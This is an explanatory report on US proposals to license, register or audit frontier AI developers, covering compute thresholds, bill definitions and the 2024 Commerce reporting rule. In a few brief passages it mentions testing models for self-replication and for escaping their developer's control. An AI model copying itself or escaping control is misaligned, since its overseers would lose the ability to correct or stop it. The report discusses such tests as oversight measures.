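# Federal licensing proposals for frontier AI developers in the United States: what disclosure of safety testing and energy use would require

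## What a federal license for AI developers would mean, and where the idea came from

A federal license for AI developers would be permission from the United States government that a company would need to train, or to release, its most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and other researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, points out that airlines, power producers, drug makers and banks already need similar permission. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to hold a license. Since May 2023, though, senators, companies and academics have proposed several forms of license, along with milder requirements such as registering with an agency or publishing test results.

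Safety testing has been part of the licensing idea from the start, while energy reporting has mostly moved in separate bills, such as the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act that Senator Ed Markey introduced in February 2024. The best-known early blueprint for licensing is a short framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced in September 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office makes pre-deployment testing a condition of the license and does not mention electricity.

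### From training run to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was one when the licensing debate began. Anderljung and colleagues instead define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities posing severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They use "could" because nobody can reliably predict which model will have such an ability, so rules that required proof of danger would take effect only after the dangerous model already existed.

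Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This takes a lot of hardware. The Iowa data center that Microsoft built for OpenAI's GPT models held more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors when it opened in 2020, according to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a May 2023 policy paper. Next, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to make the model more helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

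Testing comes next, though it overlaps with this second stage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the process for GPT-4 in his written evidence to Congress, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving the finished model before releasing it to the public. Outside specialists tried to make the model misbehave, including by asking it about weapons, which is called red-teaming. A separate group, the Alignment Research Center, ran a preliminary check on whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

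A developer can release a model as a chatbot, as a paid connection for other companies' software, or by publishing its weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download. What the model can do can change after release. Users found after release that telling a language model to reason step by step made it noticeably better at solving problems, and customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to other software.

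Government could therefore step in before a large training run starts, at checkpoints during the run, when a finished model is in use only inside the company, just before deployment, or afterwards, when accidents and new abilities are discovered. The early points matter because a model can leak before its public release. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model only with researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted the weights on public websites. Companies also use new models internally before they sell them. A license that applied only to public release would not cover leaked models or internal use.

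### What each duty would change on release day

Suppose an imaginary company, Tamarack, has finished a frontier model and wants to launch it on a Tuesday in March.

Under a public disclosure law, Tamarack posts a document describing its tests and safety rules, then launches without an official having to read it first. If the document contains false statements, Tamarack may face a penalty months later. Until then, the only pressure comes from customers, journalists and researchers who read it closely.

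Registration would also require Tamarack to file with a government agency before Tuesday's launch, stating who it is, what model it has built and whatever else the law lists. A clerk may send back an incomplete form, but the agency does not judge whether the model is safe, and the launch goes ahead.

A duty to report to the government would require Tamarack to disclose more. It would have to send officials test results or accounts of serious incidents, some of them too sensitive to publish. On Tuesday morning, those officials may know that the model is alarmingly good at breaking into computer networks. With a reporting law alone, all they can do about the launch is call the company and object.

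In an outside audit, a third party compares Tamarack's tests and records with a standard and writes an opinion. The company has to book the auditor long before March. Depending on the statute, a bad opinion may embarrass the company or be grounds for a fine. If the law forbids release without a clean opinion, the auditor in effect holds the power to license.

If the law gives the government the power to stop a model, Tamarack can launch on Tuesday unless an official orders it not to. The government must learn of the danger in time, justify the order, and probably defend its reasons in court.

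A license reverses that default. Tamarack must wait for permission, and if the agency is short of staff or undecided, it cannot launch on Tuesday. The company has to show that it meets the conditions, and it can lose the license later if it stops meeting them. Most of the argument over licensing is about this reversal, because it determines who loses out from delay and doubt. Anderljung and colleagues were open to licenses but thought them warranted only for the highest-risk AI work, where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

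They also distinguished a license to deploy, which resembles drug approval, from a license to develop. A license to develop would have applied to Tamarack long before March, and might have required protection against theft and a written risk assessment before the training run began.

These duties can be combined, and a license usually includes several of the others as conditions. The labels can also mislead. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would license outside assessors and only require developers to register, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

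### How the idea reached Congress

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing on AI oversight on May 16, 2023. Altman suggested that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, according to the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*. In his written testimony, he asked more loosely for "licensing or registration requirements". Licensing and registration differ greatly, as the Tamarack example shows.

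Under questioning Altman came down on the side of a license. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI with nuclear power: nobody can simply decide one morning to build a reactor, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. Should AI tools need a license too? "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, and agreed that the agency should be able to take the license away. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed:

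- a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities";
- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control;
- audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman narrowed the proposal in reply, saying the license was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks, rather than for what models could do in 2023.

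The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, but accepted that some tools might need a license. Among the senators, the law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a new federal AI agency.

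Microsoft endorsed Altman's call nine days later in *Governing AI*, which proposed that licensed developers notify the regulator before large training runs, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and have them tested internally and externally before release. It also proposed licensing the data centers where frontier models run. The conditions for that second license covered cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and possibly export controls, but not energy use. Microsoft's support was hardly independent, since the company had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and ran its models.

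Blumenthal and Hawley's framework followed on September 8, with an independent oversight body to run the licensing. Its wording again mixed licensing with registration, since companies would "register" under what the heading called a licensing regime. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed the plan before the subcommittee four days later in written testimony (Smith, 2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The framework did not lead to a licensing law, and the industry's tone changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his position in 2023.

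### Chronology, May 2023 to December 2026

- **May 16, 2023:** Altman asks a Senate subcommittee for an agency that licenses powerful AI models.
- **May 25, 2023:** Microsoft proposes licenses for frontier models and for the data centers that run them.
- **July 2023:** The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by AI companies.
- **September 8, 2023:** Blumenthal and Hawley announce their licensing framework.
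- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report to the government.
- **February 1, 2024:** Markey introduces the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act.
- **September 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes a rule for regular reports from frontier developers.
- **December 2024:** Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues introduce S. 5616, which would create a federal review office for frontier models.
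- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order.
- **September 29, 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers.
- **December 2025:** New York enacts its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.
- **June 4, 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offer a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
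- **June 25, 2026:** A new House bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- **July 23, 2026:** Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
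- **September 14, 2026:** Senate negotiators are working on a draft with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).
- **September 17, 2026:** Eleven AI bills have cleared committee over the summer and none has reached the House floor, by the count in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
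- **November 19, 2026:** Three House members outline the SAFE AI Act, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- **Early December 2026:** Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act, which includes a license, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### The position in December 2026

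Of the three substantial frontier AI proposals before Congress, only the MONITOR Act is a licensing bill. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, and Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, which Tamarack calls a power to stop.

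The binding rules so far come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Ziosi and twelve coauthors argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out its law will matter well beyond the state.

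Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027. They won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats, as Mesa reported for Newsweek in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors of all three proposals would have to introduce them again. They would also need Republican support, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can still veto bills. So far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

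## Which models and developers would be covered

A developer would need a license only if its model met a legal definition. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework covered companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as an example, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This wording was too vague for a developer to tell whether a model half as good as GPT-4 needed a license, or whether GPT-4 itself would still need one in 2026.

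Most later proposals instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced that threshold for its reporting requirement and set a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order is no longer in force, but the drafters of later bills kept 10^26. The European Union chose 10^25 for the general-purpose models subject to the strictest requirements under its AI Act.

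### The definitions compared

Drafters have mostly added conditions to the operations count. S. 5616, the Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, added a condition about a model's purpose. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) added tiers based on the developer's revenue and spending. Its sponsors had published an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

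| Proposal | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Companies that develop them |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | More than 10^26 operations; accessible to users in the United States; and either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities | Anyone who develops, trains, fine-tunes or creates such a model |
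| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations, including later training | Anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Large: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
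| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | "Frontier" models, with no figure in the sponsors' announcement | "Frontier labs" |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | "Advanced AI models" | Companies that want to release one |

The FRONTIER Act figures come from the July text, which Trahan has since revised. The wording in the last two rows comes from descriptions of the bills. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act as a set of requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence". Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the MONITOR Act as aimed at "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". These phrases are no clearer about which companies would be covered than the 2023 framework was. But according to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment, so a developer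 could not avoid the act by using a model only internally.

S. 5616 is less clear about models that only their developer's own staff can use, because it required a covered model to be "accessible to users in the United States". The bill also covered data centers with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the figure in Biden's order. At full capacity, such a center would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, so they would take about a month to reach that total.

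S. 5616 would cover more than model developers, but few American laws do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

The FRONTIER Act would divide developers into three tiers with different duties. Every company above the compute threshold would publish a report when it deploys a model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A large developer would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer would do all this and also retain a government-licensed outside assessor. The June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, however much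 they had spent on training. The July bill removed that exemption only for the lowest tier, since developers must still meet both revenue and spending thresholds to fall into the upper tiers.

The revenue and spending tests are carefully drafted in some places. Spending counts whether accountants treat it as an expense or an investment, and the 36-month window moves forward on the first of every month, so a company cannot plan around a fiscal year. Other parts need work. The bill adds in the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly, which is almost certainly not what the sponsors meant. The spending that counts includes training, security and evaluation but not serving customers, so a company that uses one data center for both kinds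 of work would have to divide the center's costs between them.

Much of this structure comes from California. Before SB 53 passed, legislators excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025). They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer and directed the state's technology department to recommend changes each year.

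Blumenthal and Hawley also moved to a compute-based test for coverage. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make federal testing mandatory for any developer whose systems cross a set threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

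**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or piece of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how each parameter should change takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, notably the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows as texts get longer.

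Meta published both numbers for its Llama 3.1 405B model in July 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. The same model would have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens.

An outsider who does not know the number of tokens can estimate training compute from the hardware. Meta reported using about 30.8 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours for this model. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and Meta said the chips achieved roughly 40 percent of that speed. The product is about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two methods differ by about 15 percent, which matters only to a company close to the threshold. The chip-hours are also a natural starting point for estimating electricity use.

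For a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only part of its network, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token, because the rest add no computation. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too many. Both figures are below 10^26, but under a threshold of 10^25 the mistake would cause an exempt model to be treated as covered.

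The statutory definitions do not always settle which computing counts toward a model's training total. A developer may abandon a training run halfway and start again, or use a large amount of computing to generate synthetic training data. A regulator would have to decide whether that computing counts as training the final model.

### What an operations count misses

Developers used to spend nearly all of a model's training compute on pre-training. They now put much more into later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A developer might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If the law counted only pre-training, the model would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act counts both, along with fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so this developer would become a frontier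 developer during reinforcement learning. S. 5616 referred to the "total quantity" of compute, which probably has the same effect, but it did not state this explicitly.

Even a full count of training compute can rank a less capable model above a more capable one. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used fewer total operations to train GPT-5 than the less capable GPT-4.5. It attributed this to OpenAI's focus on the later stage of training, where each operation then brought more improvement.

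None of the definitions in the table counts the computing a model uses while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, does better on hard problems when it has longer to reason before it replies. A customer can also have a model try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt, which makes the answer about a hundred times as expensive but doesn't change the training compute. A model just under the threshold that can use a lot of computing for each answer might therefore be more dangerous than one over the threshold that has to reply at once.

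A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its large R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that the 32-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. The small model benefits from the computing used to train the large one, but the FRONTIER Act would probably count only the computing used to train the small model itself. The bill adds up changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", and a new model trained on another model's answers is not a changed version of that other model.

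The threshold also becomes less effective over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues examined more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, performance that required 10^26 operations would require 10^25 about 27 months later. At the slowest rate in the range, the tenfold drop would take less than four years.

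The FRONTIER Act would let the new under secretary for AI security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official would have to choose levels that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Better efficiency is mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the official found in 2028 that models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could help design a biological weapon, the official would have to ask Congress to amend the law.

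There is a case for limiting officials this way, because companies decide years ahead what to build, and a regulator free to lower the threshold could bring in a large part of the industry without a vote in Congress. But the other proposals included ways to lower the threshold without giving that power to one official. S. 5616 would have required the commerce secretary to send Congress recommended changes at least every two years, based on what models could do in the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber fields. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have recommended updates every year from 2028.

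### How many models would cross the line

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend the operations count as a first filter for picking out models that need a closer look. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and developers can estimate it before a run begins, when no one can yet test the model. Outsiders can check the count against the number of chips used and how long they ran. A threshold also exempts small companies automatically, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler warn against using the count alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

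By contrast, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Hooker compared Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it seven months later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Hooker preferred thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

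The two positions are closer than they look. Hooker's examples show that a model below the threshold can outperform one above it, which is a serious objection if no one examines models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler never claimed that such a model was safe. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations can pick out the very largest models of its day, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous ones and gets worse as training becomes more efficient.

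Another problem is that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Over 30 AI Models Have Been Trained at the Scale of GPT-4* (2025) found more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, just over two years after GPT-4 became the first. Epoch multiplied parameters by tokens where developers had published both. It estimated the rest from hardware and training time, or from test scores, so some entries are educated guesses.

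Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the total computing that companies will devote to AI, divides it among models of different sizes in line with past patterns, and counts how many would pass each threshold. Its 90 percent ranges for the end of 2028 are 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25. The number of new models passing these fixed thresholds would grow each year, whereas a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

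The number of covered models would largely determine the workload of an agency that must approve each one before release. An office with a few dozen specialists could perhaps examine 15 models a year properly, but with a hundred it would have to review them superficially or keep companies waiting. A threshold that rises as models grow has its own drawback, because it would release the previous largest models from oversight when someone trained a bigger one, even though they would be no safer than before.

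The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 became a political dispute in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft bill, which used the lower number, began circulating in Congress. David Sacks, the venture investor Trump picked as White House AI adviser after the 2024 election, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks had a point about the numbers, since Kumar and Manning's forecasts are roughly twice as high at 10^25 as at 10^26, and a growing number of companies can afford runs at the lower level.

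But a bill with a lower threshold can cover many companies while requiring little of each. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder.

### Tests based on the company, the capability or the use

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the largest AI developers as companies, much as governments supervise banks, rather than basing coverage on individual models. Spending on AI research and development is one possible trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its models, such as how well it protects their weights or what it lets unreleased models do internally. A company-based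 test would also save the regulator from having to decide which of several related versions counts as a new model.

A spending threshold has some of the same faults as a compute threshold. It measures what goes into a model, and as training gets cheaper, a company will need less money to build something dangerous. It can also catch a company that spends heavily on harmless work. The FRONTIER Act addresses the second problem by applying the compute test first and using spending only to decide how much a company must do. That order seems sensible, although the compute test still decides who is covered, so all of its weaknesses remain.

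A capability test would base coverage directly on the abilities people worry about. For example, the law could cover any model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, regardless of the model's size or its developer's wealth. But someone would have to test the model to learn whether the law applies to it, which is impossible before training. After training, the result depends on how thorough the testers are, and a developer that wants to stay exempt has little reason to be thorough. Keeping the definition secret can also make it harder for companies to comply, and the Trump administration does not publish the one it uses for its 2026 review of new models.

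A law that uses compute to determine which developers it covers can still take model capabilities into account. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework must set risk thresholds and explain how the company checks each model against them before deciding whether to deploy it or use it internally. The operations count determines which companies must make these checks, and the test results then guide their decisions. Heim and Koessler recommended a similar approach.

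Use-based tests suit products with a single purpose. A facial recognition system for the police has an obvious purpose and customer, so that half of the 2023 framework was easier to apply than the half about general-purpose models. A frontier model may draft a lease for one user and look for security flaws in a bank's software for another. Its developer cannot list its uses in advance or observe them once the weights are public.

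### Three firms under each test

Three more imaginary companies show how differently these tests sort the industry.

Hornbeam is a laboratory with no product. It has spent $4 billion of investors' money on AI in three years and used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only its staff can use. Pinyon is a small open-weight developer with revenue of $5 million. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, many of them written by a stronger model, and the formula gives 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Sumac downloaded another company's open-weight model, which had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and used 10^23 more to make it good at finding software flaws. It sells the resulting model, taking in $300 million over three years while spending $50 million on AI.

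| Test | Hornbeam | Pinyon | Sumac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| S. 5616 | Doubtful while only staff have access | No | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | No, for lack of revenue | No | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, lowest tier | No | Unclear; lowest tier at most |
| AI spending of $1 billion over three years, with no other condition | Yes | No | No |
| Measured dangerous capability | If tests find one | If tests find one | If tests find one |
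| High-risk use | No customers yet | Falls on Pinyon's users | Yes, if the law lists cybersecurity |

Hornbeam has spent four times the amount required of a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but it stays in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. Its main regular duty there is to publish a report when it deploys a model, and it has no plans to deploy one. It would have to report serious incidents, and the commerce secretary could order it to stop using the model in an emergency. Otherwise, it could run a model at three times the Act's threshold for years without a published safety framework or an audit. Once its revenue exceeds $50 million, it becomes a large developer and must publish its framework within 90 days or by a year after enactment, whichever is later. Changing "both" to "either" in the definition of a large developer would close the gap, but it would also bring in companies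 like Sumac, which have the revenue but spend little on AI. Dropping the revenue condition and keeping the spending one would cover Hornbeam without changing Sumac's status.

Pinyon falls outside every test in the table that uses a compute or spending threshold. This is usually the right result, since a 30-billion-parameter model from a small company rarely needs a federal agency's attention, and heavy paperwork could put the company out of business. But if borrowed training data has made the model good at something dangerous, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cannot reach it either, because they apply only to frontier models. Only a capability test would detect this, and somebody other than Pinyon would probably have to run it.

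Sumac is the hardest case for the drafters. S. 5616 covers anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, so Sumac would have been a covered developer even though it added only one operation for every two thousand in the original training run. Under the FRONTIER Act, Sumac's model exceeds 10^26 operations if the original run is counted, but the duties fall on a company that "has trained" a frontier model, and it is uncertain whether Sumac's light retraining qualifies. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for a "substantial modification", which might help resolve this.

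The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models offer a simpler rule of thumb. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Sumac, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, hundreds of times what it used. Sumac would know before it started work whether the rule covered it, but the rule would also exempt a company that used a small amount of well-chosen extra training to turn a cautious general-purpose model into a very good tool for breaking into computers.

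## Registration: what a developer would file before it trains or releases a model

The federal government has once required AI developers to report on their largest models, under an order that lasted less than 15 months. Section 4.2 of President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. It set compute thresholds to determine which models counted until Commerce wrote its own technical test.

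Those companies had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws and the ability to self-replicate, along with whatever they had done to fix the problems.

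Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, even if they trained no models.

### A Korean War statute

Biden could compel these answers only under a law passed by Congress, and he chose the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 of the Act lets the president collect information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce used this power on January 26, 2024, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later, the White House said it had used the Act to "compel" developers to report, according to Norman-Diamond (2024) of Fox News.

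Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains that under the existing rules, companies didn't have to report anything until Commerce sent them a survey. Surveys only reach companies that officials already know about. The rule Commerce proposed that September would have required companies to come forward themselves every quarter, with no end date.

Critics thought this stretched the Act too far. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply-chain and production crises. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposed rule an abuse of emergency powers and asked Commerce to withdraw it. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, accepted that section 705 had mostly been used for one-off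 industry surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994. But the Act doesn't require a survey to end, and Congress has widened its definition of national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure.

Bullock's argument about the text is stronger. Still, the choice of statute forced Commerce to argue, oddly, that it was asking about bioweapons tests partly to learn whether the defense industry needed more investment. A law written for AI could have said that the government wants to know which models are dangerous.

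### The rule proposed in September 2024

The proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The first email would only have to identify the activity. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects in Biden's order and on anything else it considered relevant to safety or national security.

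The company had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify anything the bureau did not understand. After reporting an activity, it had to file a report in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing new to report. A company that refused could face criminal prosecution, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The rule gave the bureau no power to stop a training run or a model's release, whatever the company reported.

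The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) disputed the estimate, arguing that each report would need input from engineers, red-teamers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions.

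The estimate was probably too low, but even if the true figure were ten times as high, each company would need only about two full-time employees to do the work, a small expense next to the cost of a 10^26-operation training run. The companies did not oppose reporting in principle. Bullock found that Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted the questions standardized and limited to national security.

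Some other objections had more substance. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), pointed out that asking who "owns" the weights makes little sense for an open-source model with many informal contributors. The software trade group SIIA (2024) objected to sending such sensitive material by email. Encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does not help if a thief has broken into the inbox that receives both. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and its quarterly schedule, but also suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

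Other supporters thought quarterly reports were too slow. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that a sudden breakthrough could fall between two filings, and wanted the bureau to be able to ask for extra reports. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, proposed that companies report any unforeseen dangerous ability within a week of finding it.

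The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce had still not finished the rule in mid-November, according to the policy database AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and no final rule followed. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have let the requirement continue without the order. Trump's 2026 order on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

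### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put a filing requirement into statute, but a much less demanding one. Under section 4(k) of the July House text, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the under secretary for AI security. The requirement would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

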